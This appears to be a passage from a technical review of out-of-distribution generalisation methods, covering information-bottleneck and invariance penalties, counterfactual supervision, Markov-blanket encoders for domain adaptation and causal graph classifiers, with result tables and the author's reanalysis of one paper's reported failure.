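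Some problems require both conditions. If Y is a noisy version of X₁, X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, and X₃ is a noisy copy of Y whose reliability varies across environments, then invariance rules out X₃ and compression rules out X₂. Since people rarely know which kind of problem they have, Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both penalties.

Invariance rules out X₃ only if the loss depends on probabilities. If the loss only counts errors, as in the classification theorem, "guess whatever X₃ shows" is the best rule in both environments. Similarly, "grass means cow" is the best yes-or-no rule based on the background in both countries. The difference between 80% and 90% changes the best prediction only if the loss distinguishes a forecast of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

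### Experiments

Entropy is difficult to optimise by gradient descent, so Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of T. This is reasonable because, among continuous variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so a low variance puts a ceiling on the entropy. The training loss becomes

Σ_e (R_e + λ × invariance penalty + γ Var(T)).

In the two-input example, with inputs coded as −1 and 1 and an exponential loss, the variance penalty alone puts the minimum exactly at w₂ = 0. Ordinary gradient descent also approaches w₂/w₁ = 0, but very slowly. With 90% agreement and γ = 0.58, the ratio falls below 0.001 with the penalty while it is still at least 0.09 under ordinary gradient descent.

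The next table gives test accuracy in per cent for four methods: ordinary training, training with either penalty, and training with both.

| Data | Ordinary | Compression | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cows and camels, 3 environments | 58 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Simulated cows and camels, 6 environments | 63 | 98 | 54 | 57 |
| Coloured digits, clean labels | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
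| Coloured digits, noisy labels | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the simulation, the background matches the animal in at least 90% of training cases, and the background features are 100 times larger than the animal features. Compression alone works almost perfectly. With six environments, adding the invariance penalty reduces accuracy to below that of ordinary training. The theorem covers this combination too, so the cause must be the approximations, the optimiser or the choice of penalty weights.

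The clean-label digits are also a fully informative case. Each of the ten digits has its own colour in nearly all training images, but colours are random at test time. Compression adds 11.5 points, and the gain persists regardless of which environment's data is used to choose the penalty weights. But a network trained without the colour correlation reaches 99.0%, so compression closes only about 30% of the gap.

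In the noisy-label version, which is the partially informative case, the task is to say whether a digit is below 5, and 25% of labels are wrong. Colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% at test. A network that identified every digit correctly would score 75% in every environment, and one that used only colour would score 10% at test. Invariance comes fairly close to 75%. Compression scores 50.2%, which is well above ordinary training but about what a classifier that ignored the image would score.

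Those results also depended on test data, because Ahuja and colleagues followed earlier practice and chose the penalty weights using 2,500 labelled images from the test distribution. When they chose the weights using data from the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. A network that uses colour does better on validation images from the training environments, so this procedure selects penalty weights that let the network keep using it. Someone without labelled data from the new environment could not have obtained the 67%.

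Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, with one location held out for testing. The 6.6-point gain from compression is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 4.4 points for ordinary training and 2.1 for compression. In the COCO data, each kind of object usually appears on its own background colour, and the test backgrounds have new colours. Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the penalty weights on COCO, so the 9-point gain there is the clearest evidence that compression helps on photographs, though accuracy remains low.

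Deng and Jia (2022) weakened the evidence from the simulation when they later repeated it with two models in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. With a single linear classifier, ordinary training gave a test error of 45% to 50%. Adding a linear layer before the classifier reduced the error to zero without any compression penalty. The extra layer changes only the path that gradient descent takes, not the set of classifiers the model can represent. As in the two-input example, the compression penalty mainly helps an optimiser reach a solution that the ordinary training objective also allows.

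### Six points and a reversed feature

Deng and Jia also constructed a case in which the compression penalty selects the wrong feature. The causal feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability in every environment, and Y is 1 when it is positive and 0 otherwise, with no label noise. The spurious feature is 1 when Y = 1 and −1 when Y = 0 in the first training environment, and 0.5 and −0.5 in the second. At test time, it is −1 when Y = 1 and 1 when Y = 0.

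In training, the sign of the spurious feature always gives the right label. The rule "predict 1 if the feature is positive" makes no errors in either environment, so it satisfies the invariance condition. The choice between features is then up to the entropy penalty:

| What T contains | Entropy in each training environment, bits | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causal feature | 2.585 | 0 | 0 |
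| The spurious feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the sign of the causal feature | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The causal feature has six equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. The spurious feature has two values in each environment and 1 bit of entropy. A linear T that mixes the two features and makes no errors still takes at least six values. The penalty therefore selects the spurious feature alone, and every test prediction is wrong. Pooling the environments before computing entropy would not help, because the spurious feature would then have four values and 2 bits of entropy, still less than the causal feature.

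Deng and Jia consider only linear representations, which rules out the last row of the table. A nonlinear encoder could keep just the sign of the causal feature, which takes 1 bit, the same as the spurious feature. No zero-error representation can use fewer bits, since Y has 1 bit of entropy. With a nonlinear encoder, the objective would therefore favor neither feature.

The six-point example is consistent with the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues because it violates the theorem's third assumption, that G = MF + E with E independent of F. The spurious feature depends on the sign of F, and the residual from any linear function of F still depends on F. Support overlap does hold, since all six causal values occur in training. Step 3 of the proof needs every noise value to occur with every value of F, so that some inputs show how the classifier behaves when the spurious part points the wrong way.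 The example has no such inputs in training.

A second example in the same paper reverses the direction of dependence, so that the causal feature equals the spurious one plus noise. The spurious feature is always −2 in the first environment, where every label is 0, and always 2 in the second, where every label is 1. Because it is constant within each environment, it takes zero bits to encode there, even though it only identifies the environment. A classifier based on it mislabels half the test cases.

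Deng and Jia prove that all four methods in the table of experiments fail whenever a linear classifier can separate the training labels using spurious features alone and those features have lower entropy than the causal ones. Such separation is easy in high dimensions. Suppose the spurious features take one random value for each label in each environment, so that n environments give 2n points. If there are at least 2n spurious dimensions, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the points by label. Deng and Jia tested this with 100 to 10,000 dimensions and as many random points as dimensions, and a linear classifier fitted random labels without error in all 100 trials at each size. Images have thousands of dimensions, and few datasets have that many environments.

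### Asking about edited inputs

Their repair, counterfactual supervision, adds information that the training data lack. It works as follows:

1. Train with the compression penalty and find which directions of the input T uses.

2. Take one training example and make two edited copies. Set the directions that T uses to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave everything else alone.

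3. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, the directions matter to Y, so keep the classifier.

4. If the labels are the same, T was using spurious features. Delete those directions from the data and start again.

In the six-point example, the first round selects the spurious feature. Editing that feature leaves the causal feature at, say, 3, so both copies get the label 1 and the method deletes the spurious feature. Only the causal feature remains in the second round. Setting it to large negative and positive values gives different labels, and the method stops with a classifier that makes no test errors.

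Asking the annotator this question is a small intervention because it tests whether setting T changes Y, which the causal objective also measures. Y must therefore be something that edits can change, such as an annotator's label, rather than the digit a writer intended.

Deng and Jia prove that the method succeeds for three kinds of linear spurious correlation, even with a single training environment. They also relax support overlap by allowing new test values of the causal features, provided that every linear classifier that is optimal for the training values remains optimal for the test values. Their proof for spurious features generated by the label assumes that the noise averages zero for each label. The six-point example violates this assumption, but the two rounds above show that the method still works there.

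In a simulation with three environments, where the label generates a low-entropy spurious feature, ordinary training had a test error of 18%. The compression penalty raised it to 50%. Counterfactual supervision brought it down to 11%. When Deng and Jia tried ten settings of the penalties and learning rates instead of three, the error with compression stayed at 50%, counterfactual supervision reached 1%, and invariance alone reached 2%. With more tuning, counterfactual supervision's advantage over invariance nearly disappears in this simulation.

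On noisy-label coloured digits, built with the same error rates as before, counterfactual supervision reached 60.0% accuracy. Ordinary training and compression each scored 9.9%, invariance 20.4%, and the two penalties together 43.8%. Invariance scored 67.0% in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, which used a different setup and more tuning, so the comparison here probably understates what invariance can do. Counterfactual supervision's 60.0% is better than guessing but well short of the 75% that a perfect digit reader would get.

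The method's guarantee covers only linear representations. Deng and Jia name this as its main limit, along with its use of variance in place of entropy and its need for extra labels. The edits may also be hard to label, because pushing a learned direction to an extreme value in a photograph may not produce anything a person would recognise as a cow or a camel.

### Later results on both penalties

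Researchers had already found problems with the invariance part of the combined loss. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that nearly satisfies the derivative penalty because it behaves like the ideal invariant predictor on almost all training inputs. It behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on all other inputs, which include nearly all test inputs if the test environment is far enough from the training ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the version with a linear classifier can fail to find the truly invariant predictor even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data, and can do worse than ordinary training in new environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concludes that the derivative penalty does not reliably produce invariance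 and can overfit to spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that such criticisms apply to their combined loss, which contains the same penalty.

The warning about compression also applies to maximal coding rate reduction, which is not an information bottleneck but also rewards compactness. It packs each class into a compact region of the representation while spreading the classes apart. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study this method in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*. In their model, one input always equals Y, and another disagrees with Y rarely in training but almost always at test. An encoder that uses only the unreliable input can score arbitrarily close to the optimum while its test error approaches 100%. Requiring the same encoding to be optimal in every training environment does not exclude this encoder.

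The reliable input still scores strictly higher as long as the other input sometimes disagrees with Y, so an exact optimiser would choose it. But the margin can be tiny, and the observational bottleneck has the same weakness. If X₂ disagrees with X₁ in 1% of cases, copying X₂ takes as many bits as copying X₁ and provides only 0.08 bits less relevance.

They also trained an image network with this objective on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of training images show water birds on water or land birds on land. Its accuracy was 46.8% on test images with the opposite backgrounds and 10.9% on water birds on land. This supports the view that a compact representation can be built from the background as easily as from the bird, although the experiment had no bottleneck penalty.

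Other groups have combined invariance and compression with different losses. Deng and Jia describe two methods from 2022, the "invariant information bottleneck" and the "gated information bottleneck", as similar in aim to the method of Ahuja and colleagues. They note that the analysis of the gated version covers only spurious features that are independent of the causal ones. It therefore omits correlations between spurious and causal features, which cause most of the problems in this setting.

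### What environments can replace

With data from several environments, a learner can reject a feature because its relation to Y changes between them, without a causal graph, an experiment, or anyone identifying or measuring the confounder. The data still has to be divided into suitable groups. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns the division from auxiliary information about each example and so needs no environment labels.

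*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) argues that the second country in the cow example is unnecessary. Grass appears with only 80% of the cows in the first dataset, so it cannot be what makes something a cow. This argument works when the causal features determine the label exactly. In the noisy-label digits, the digit matches the label only 75% of the time, so the same argument would rule out the digit as well as colour, which matches the label 80% or 90% of the time.

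Adding environments cannot help detect a spurious correlation that is equally strong in all of them. If X₁ is unmeasured and X₂ agrees with it 90% of the time in every environment, P(Y|x₂) is the same in all of them, and both penalties allow a T that copies X₂. Data from the environments also cannot determine what happens for combinations of features that appear in none of them, as the six points demonstrate.

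Stability across environments is not evidence of causation. In one simulation that Ahuja and colleagues used, the label Y generates all the features. Its effect on some features is the same in every environment, while its effect on the others varies. An invariant representation should keep the stable features, and it will predict well in new environments. But these features are effects of Y, so the representation's interventional relevance is zero.

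## Transfer from one domain when a proxy reverses

Comparing environments requires labelled data from at least two, but often only one has labels. For example, one hospital may have given all its patients an expensive test, while a second hospital wants to predict the result without running it. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) uses causal knowledge in place of a second labelled environment. The method still scores T by observational relevance, but it restricts the encoder to inputs in the Markov blanket of Y.

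### The Markov blanket

The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes Y independent of all the others. In a causal graph without hidden variables, it consists of Y's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose Y is whether a patient has flu. Contact with an infected relative is a cause, and fever is an effect. A bacterial infection does not influence flu, but it belongs to the blanket because it can also cause a fever. Fever is therefore weaker evidence of flu in a patient known to have a bacterial infection.

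The Markov blanket of Y is suited to prediction but not to control, because it includes effects of Y, and intervening on them does not change Y. *CaberNet* (2025), which predicts the energy use of heating and cooling systems, keeps effects because a predictor that uses only causes may discard useful signals.

Once the blanket is known, the other inputs add no information about Y, so p(y|x) does not depend on them. Tavakoli and Bose's result on such inputs therefore applies, and for any β an optimal encoder can ignore everything outside the blanket.

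### The Gaussian solution

When the inputs and Y are jointly Gaussian, the bottleneck has an exact solution. Let Σ_XX be the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ_XY their covariances with the target and Σ_YY the target's own covariance. The calculation has four steps:

1. Whiten the inputs by multiplying them by Σ_XX^(−1/2). This makes them uncorrelated, each with variance 1.

2. Find the eigenvectors of Ω = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1) Σ_YX Σ_XX^(−1/2). Each eigenvalue is a squared correlation ρ² between one combination of the inputs and the target.

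3. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by Σ_XX^(−1/2) again. This "unwhitening" turns them into weights on the original inputs.

4. Use the weighted sums of the inputs as T, and predict Y from T by least squares.

In Tavakoli and Bose's account, T also contains noise of variance 1, and a direction enters T only if β exceeds 1/ρ². Its signal then has variance (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²). Changing β changes each direction's strength relative to the noise but does not rotate the directions. Javidian leaves out the noise and controls compression by choosing how many directions to keep.

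If Y is a single number, Ω has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Unwhitening its eigenvector gives weights proportional to Σ_XX^(−1) Σ_XY, the weights of ordinary least-squares regression, as Javidian notes in proving an error bound. The linear method is then ordinary regression on the blanket, and T is the regression's forecast up to scale.

The paper's main theorem is that restricting the encoder to the blanket loses nothing in the Gaussian case. For a single target, the proof is short. Split the inputs into the blanket M and the rest, N. Since N is independent of Y given M,

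Σ_NY = Σ_NM Σ_MM^(−1) Σ_MY.

The weights v = Σ_MM^(−1) Σ_MY on M and zero on N satisfy both regression equations, Σ_MM v = Σ_MY and Σ_NM v = Σ_NY. If Σ_XX is invertible, this is the only solution, so a regression on all the inputs also gives N zero weight. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call this a well-known property of least squares. Javidian proves that, with several directions, the optimal directions for all the inputs are those for the blanket, re-expressed in the larger space.

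For nonlinear or non-Gaussian data, Javidian uses the variational loss of Alemi and colleagues and gives the encoder network only the blanket values. The decoder can be Gaussian, or Laplace or Student-t if Y has outliers. The theorem about Gaussian directions does not cover this version, and the paper gives no finite-sample guarantee for it.

### Proxies that change sign

Javidian motivates the restriction with a simulation with three kinds of input. The causes C are independent standard Gaussian variables, and Y = w·C + noise, where w·C is a weighted sum of the causes. There are many proxies, each equal to a(w·C) plus its own noise. The nuisance inputs are noise around a constant b. Moving from the source domain to the new one changes a from 1 to −1 and also changes b. Y has no effects in this simulation, so its Markov blanket is C, and P(Y|C) is the same in both domains.

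Javidian fitted both linear encoders on the source domain and tested them on the new one:

| Encoder reads | R² | Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blanket | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| All inputs | −15.89 | 10.03 | 7.96 |

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of Y. Always predicting the average of Y gives an R² of 0, so the unrestricted encoder does far worse than a predictor that ignores the inputs.

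The theorem conflicts with Javidian's explanation, which is that an encoder under a tight bottleneck favors the proxies because they dominate the inputs, so its predictions reverse when they do. The proxies are outside the blanket, so the optimal unrestricted encoder gives them zero weight and should also score about 0.82. Tightening the bottleneck through β cannot change that, because it never rotates the directions. With a single target, there is only one informative direction, so there is no other for the proxies to displace.

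### What could have produced the collapse

Relying on the proxies alone would not produce an R² of −15.89. Suppose a predictor ignored C and recovered w·C perfectly from the proxies in the source domain. In the new domain it would predict −w·C, so its error would be 2(w·C) plus the noise in Y. The reported scores imply that Y has a variance of roughly 5.8, of which about 1 is noise. The predictor would then have an R² of about −2.5 and an RMSE of 4.5. Its R² could not fall below −3 whatever the variances of w·C and the noise.

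The reported RMSE is more than twice as large. In Javidian's plot, the axis for the unrestricted predictions extends to about ±20, while the true values mostly lie within about ±5. The predictions are therefore too large in magnitude and possibly also reversed. The changed nuisance inputs could add to the error, but they would shift all the predictions by the same amount rather than spread them out.

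The paper does not report the number of inputs of each kind, the noise levels or the sample size for this example, so we can only test candidate explanations. The next table gives the results for 50 proxies and the variances just given. The noise in each proxy has variance 1, except in the row for near-copies.

| Unrestricted encoder | R² in the new domain | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum, unlimited data | 0.83 | 1.0 |
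| Small ridge penalty, unlimited data | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| Unwhitening left out, unlimited data | −2.3 | 4.3 |
| Near-copies as proxies, 1,000 cases, no penalty | about −17 | about 10 |

A ridge penalty, often used for numerical stability, adds a constant to the variance of each input before the covariance matrix is inverted. It favours many small weights over a few large ones, and therefore favours 50 proxies that carry the same signal. With a constant of 0.01, the proxies supply about 70% of the signal in the forecast, while the mean squared error in the source domain rises by only 1%.

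Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that linear regression without a penalty learns no dependence on a spurious feature, on average over the noise in the labels. They also prove that a ridge penalty introduces some dependence, and that the penalty that minimises test error in the source domain lies in a range where a larger penalty increases it. Someone who tunes the penalty on source data would therefore get a model that relies on the spurious feature.

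The third row is a test of a possible coding error. Javidian's description of the method includes the unwhitening step, but the paper's step-by-step algorithm omits it. The whitened eigenvector has nonzero entries for the proxies, and unwhitening cancels them. If the code also omits this step, a one-dimensional T depends almost entirely on the proxies, however much data there is. But neither this error nor the ridge penalty explains an RMSE of 10.

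Sampling error can explain it if the proxies are almost exact copies of w·C. Suppose their noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 2.2 for w·C. In the source domain, the regression can then subtract signal from the causes and add it back through the proxies with almost no effect on its forecasts. Let g be the sum of the weights on the proxies. Its true value is zero, but with n cases and p inputs its expected squared estimate is

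E[g²] = mσ_Y² / ((n − p − 1)σ_S²),

where m is the number of proxies, and σ_Y² and σ_S² are the noise variances of Y and of each proxy. With 60 inputs and 1,000 cases, this is about 5.3. When the proxies change sign, the two parts no longer cancel, and the forecast changes by 2g(w·C). The expected squared error is then about 103. If the proxies' noise had a standard deviation of 1, the same sample would give an R² of about 0.65, so there would be no collapse.

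These values were chosen to match the reported error, so they show only that sampling error could be the cause. If it was, the estimate of g would be negative about half the time, and in those cases the forecasts would be stretched in the right direction instead of reversed. The published code could show what happened.

The restriction would still help in that case, because it removes the inputs that cause the instability. But the causal knowledge would have to come from outside the data. The average of 50 near-copies matches w·C to within about 0.014, so the source data that cannot determine the regression weights would also make it hard to discover that C belongs to the blanket and the proxies do not. Javidian's example gives the restricted encoder the correct blanket in advance.

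### What blanket invariance requires

Javidian's method assumes that P(Y|blanket) is the same in both domains. In the example above this means only that Y responds to its causes in the same way. When Y has effects, the assumption requires more, because

p(y|blanket) ∝ p(y|causes of Y) × Π p(effect|y, its other causes),

where the product runs over Y's direct effects. The distributions of Y's causes, and of the other causes of its effects, may change freely. But a change in how Y responds to its causes, or in how an effect responds to Y, will generally break the assumption.

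Pfister and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + I + noise.

All the noise has variance 1, and I is a constant that depends on the domain. The blanket contains both X₁ and X₂. If I = 0 in the source domain, regression gives each input a weight of ½. The next table compares this predictor with one that uses only X₁, by mean squared error in the new domain:

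| What changes | X₁ and X₂ | X₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| I rises from 0 to 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Y's own equation gains a constant 4 | 4.5 | 17 |

An effect of Y hurts prediction when its own mechanism changes, but helps when Y's mechanism changes, because it reflects the value Y actually took. Javidian suggests using only the causes if the invariance assumption fails, but that makes prediction much worse when Y's mechanism changes.

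It is also hard to tell which case applies. Javidian recommends comparing prediction errors in the two domains, but this requires collecting some labels in the new domain, where Y is unobserved. Data from several environments can help. Pfister and colleagues define the stable blanket, which excludes any effect of Y that an intervention targets directly, along with everything downstream of that effect. It keeps Y's causes, Y's remaining effects and the other causes of those effects. They prove that a regression on the stable blanket has the lowest squared error among regressions on sets of inputs whose relation to Y stays the same across the environments considered. If I varies across the training environments in their example, even ordinary regression on the pooled data reduces the weight on X₂ to 1/(2 + Var(I)). With a single source domain, I never varies, so the data don't show that the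 relation between X₂ and Y can change.

Hidden variables make the choice harder. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, shows that they can require including inputs with no direct link to Y, and that in some graphs no set of inputs has a stable relation to Y. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) finds that representations of a label's Markov blanket are insufficient for adaptation in many scenarios.

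Even when invariance holds, a predictor fitted to finite data may transfer poorly. Javidian bounds its excess error in the new domain by its excess error in the source domain times the largest ratio between the blanket inputs' densities in the two domains. For Gaussian inputs, any change in the mean makes this ratio unbounded, so the bound gives no guarantee. A correctly specified linear model can still extrapolate, but a neural network may not.

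### Simulated and real tests

Javidian's first comparison uses a simulated linear system of seven variables, including Y. The blanket contains five of the six possible inputs, so restricting the inputs to the blanket removes only one. The baselines are a Bayesian network fitted to the source domain, a plain neural network and a variant of the invariant information bottleneck, which is designed for comparing environments. Over five repetitions, the linear blanket method had the lowest error under both shifts tested.

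One of these shifts violates the invariance assumption by changing the constant or the noise in Y's own equation. The method may have succeeded because Y's two effects in this system still reflected Y's actual value. Javidian describes the blanket encoder's advantage as small but consistent when Y's distribution is perturbed.

The second test uses a simulated gene network with 64 variables. Javidian changed the means and variances of three genetic inputs and predicted a hidden trait:

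| Method | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, blanket only | 0.567 | 7.01 |
| Variational, blanket only | 0.121 | 10.02 |
| Invariant bottleneck variant | 0.117 | 10.05 |
| Bayesian network | −0.096 | 11.19 |
| Plain neural network | −1.771 | 17.79 |

The two blanket methods differ far more from each other than the variational one differs from the invariant bottleneck variant. This suggests that fitting a linear model to a linear system mattered more than the restriction did. Isolating the effect of the restriction would require the unrestricted linear encoder, which neither this comparison nor the seven-variable one includes.

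The real data are measurements of signalling proteins in human immune cells. Javidian trained on 853 cells stimulated through their surface receptors and tested on 913 cells treated with a chemical that directly activates one of the proteins, PKC. The task was to predict the activity of each of ten other proteins from the rest. The linear blanket method had the highest R² on four proteins and tied for the highest on four more. On Erk, it scored 0.918, compared with 0.797 for the plain neural network and 0.297 for the Bayesian network. On Jnk, it tied for first with −0.25, so every method did worse than predicting the average.

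On five of the ten proteins, the linear blanket method and the Bayesian network scored within 0.0001 of each other. On three others, the network's R² was within 0.005 of zero. Both patterns would appear if the network predicted each protein only from its causes. For a protein without effects, this would be the same regression as the blanket method, and for a protein without causes, the network could only predict the average. The gains over the network may therefore come from using effects as inputs rather than from compression.

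The restriction did not make the variational version reliable either. Its R² of 0.42 on the protein PIP2 was the best of any method, but its −4.67 on PKA was the worst result in the comparison. The linear method scored 0.46 on PKA using the same blanket.

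## Graph classification and multimodal language

Javidian's encoder requires a list of the inputs that belong to the Markov blanket. Nobody can supply such a list for the atoms of a molecule or the frames of a video, so researchers often train deep networks to learn which part of the input is causal. Two recent methods, GCIB for classifying graphs and CaMIB for detecting sentiment, humour and sarcasm in recorded speech, combine this idea with an information bottleneck. Both imitate an intervention by randomly recombining parts of different training examples.

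### A causal objective for graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by repeatedly mixing in the vectors of its neighbours. Du, Wang and colleagues, in *GCIB*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, take over the objective of Simoes and colleagues, I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)), with the graph as X. They replace both terms with bounds like those of Alemi and colleagues. The compression bound is the same, and the relevance bound again uses a decoder r(y|t):

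−I_c(Y|do(T)) ≤ −E[log r(y|t)],

where y is drawn from P(Y|do(t)). Evaluating this bound takes labels that result from setting T, but the training data contain only the labels of graphs as collected.

### One training step

GCIB gets around this as follows:

1. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node, and a small second network turns each vector into a weight. The product of two nodes' weights is the score of the edge between them.

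2. The highest-scoring edges, up to a preset share of the graph, form the supposedly causal subgraph. The other edges form the remainder.

3. Another graph neural network encodes the causal subgraph as a Gaussian, from which the method draws T. It also encodes the remainder as a second representation, U.

4. One classifier predicts Y from T, and another predicts Y from U.

5. The method stores every T and every U. For each stored U it picks a stored T at random, usually from a different graph. It then multiplies the class scores from T by the scores from U, after squashing the latter to between 0 and 1.

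6. It updates the networks to reduce the sum of three terms: the compression bound, λ times the classification loss from T alone, and β times the classification loss on the random pairs. The correct label for a pair is the label of the graph that supplied T.

The mask, the stored representations and the combined prediction come from DIR, an earlier method that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*. DIR has no compression term.

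### What random pairing computes

In a random pair, T and U are independent. Du and colleagues describe this as the intervention do(T=t), whereas Wu and colleagues describe it as an intervention on the remainder, do(U=u). Shuffling fits either description because it treats the two parts alike, except that each pair keeps the label of its T.

GCIB assumes that the label stays the same when the remainder of a molecule is replaced, but a chemist who made that replacement would have to measure the new molecule's properties. Deng and Jia's counterfactual supervision also edits part of the input, but a person labels the result.

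The assumption has a consequence that is easy to calculate. Let U′ be the randomly chosen remainder. It is independent of T and Y together, so it cannot help predict Y, and the lowest achievable loss on the pairs is

H(Y|T,U′) = H(Y|T).

Subtracting this from H(Y) gives I(Y;T), the observational relevance of T. With enough data and flexible classifiers, the pairs therefore lead to the same optimum as classification from T alone. The whole loss becomes an ordinary observational bottleneck over subgraphs, with a weight of λ + β on relevance. Pairing can still affect what a real network learns, for instance by making its predictions less sensitive to the remainder. But it does not make the objective favor a cause over a shortcut that predicts Y equally well.

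Random recombination was first used in graph classification as a form of back-door adjustment. In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) apply the back-door formula with a graph's causal part c as the input and its shortcut part u as the confounder. Their method, CAL, adds the representation of one graph's causal part to that of another graph's shortcut part and predicts the first graph's label. Because Y is the network's prediction in their causal diagram, the method performs a real intervention when it sets part of the network's internal state and observes the output. This intervention shows how the network responds to U, but not how a molecule's property responds to a change in its atoms, which I_c(Y|do(T)) measures when Y is the label.

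The formula can also give the wrong answer when u is an effect of the label Y rather than a confounder. Suppose the causal part matches a binary label 75% of the time, and the label then produces a spurious part that matches it 85% of the time. Setting the causal part to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.75, but adjusting for the spurious part as if it were a confounder gives 0.65. *Context-aware Graph Causality Inference for Few-Shot Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) instead assumes that the two parts are independent. Then P(u|c) = P(u), so the adjustment gives the same result as ordinary conditioning and there is no confounding to remove.

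### When the network splits the graph wrongly

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, analyse what recombination does if the learned split is wrong. Each of their graphs has a stable piece and a spurious piece. In one example, the stable piece matches the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the spurious piece matches it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. Across the pooled environments, the spurious piece matches the label 85% of the time.

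T has an observational relevance of 0.189 bits if it contains the stable piece and 0.390 bits if it contains the spurious piece, so a network with room for only one piece will put the spurious piece in T. Recombination then reinforces this mistake by shuffling the stable piece, which ends up matching the label only half the time, while the spurious piece still matches 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove this result in general for a reversed split.

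*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) shows that the spurious part of an input carries more information about the label than the causal part whenever the label is a very noisy function of its cause and the spurious part is a much less noisy function of the label.

Sometimes the data are not enough to tell the stable piece from the spurious one. Suppose the stable piece matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, and the spurious piece matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In the pooled data both match 80% of the time, and swapping the two pieces leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find the stable piece unless we also assume that every spurious correlation varies somewhere in the training data and that the same kind of correlation,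 stable or spurious, is the stronger one throughout.

### GCIB's results

The main synthetic test, Spurious-Motif, avoids this problem because the cause determines the label exactly. Wu and colleagues built each graph by attaching a motif (a cycle, house or crane), which is the label, to a base (a tree, ladder or wheel). In training, each motif appears on its matching base with probability b and on each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. The test set pairs motifs and bases at random and includes some larger bases. This comes closer to an intervention than GCIB's training step does, since every new combination is labeled by its motif.

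Du and colleagues compared GCIB with ten other methods, and the next table shows five of the eleven. SIB uses compression without an intervention, DIR uses random pairing without compression, and IBCS combines a bottleneck with a search for stable features. The first five columns give accuracy and the last four give AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. All values are percentages.

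| Method | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | MNIST-75sp | Graph-SST2 | Molhiv | Molbace | PROTEINS | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.3 | 40.1 | 38.7 | 14.3 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 83.2 |
| SIB | 55.2 | 50.7 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 86.5 |
| DIR | 53.8 | 48.5 | 44.6 | 20.7 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
| IBCS | 73.2 | 70.6 | 53.5 | 25.5 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
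| GCIB | 75.1 | 71.4 | 55.1 | 26.7 | 85.3 | 80.7 | 82.5 | 83.6 | 89.2 |

GCIB scored highest in every column. On the synthetic data, it led IBCS by 0.8 to 1.9 points, which is small relative to the standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.6 points. The six real datasets cover molecules, proteins, and images and sentences converted to graphs. On these, GCIB averaged 6.2 points more than ordinary training and 1.6 more than IBCS.

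The results in the synthetic columns are odd if GCIB works by removing spurious correlations. At b = 0.3, the matching base appears slightly less often than chance, and the base carries only 0.004 bits about the label, compared with 0.66 bits at b = 0.8. Yet GCIB's lead over ordinary training is 31 points at b = 0.3 and only 16 at b = 0.8. Most of the gain at b = 0.3 must have another source, perhaps better handling of the larger bases in the test set.

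A classifier that used only the motif should be about equally accurate at every b. GCIB's accuracy falls by 20 points between b = 0.3 and b = 0.8, so it still relies on the base, or at least learns the motif less well when the base also predicts the label well. The accuracy of ordinary training falls by only 6 points, but it starts close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it has little room to fall.

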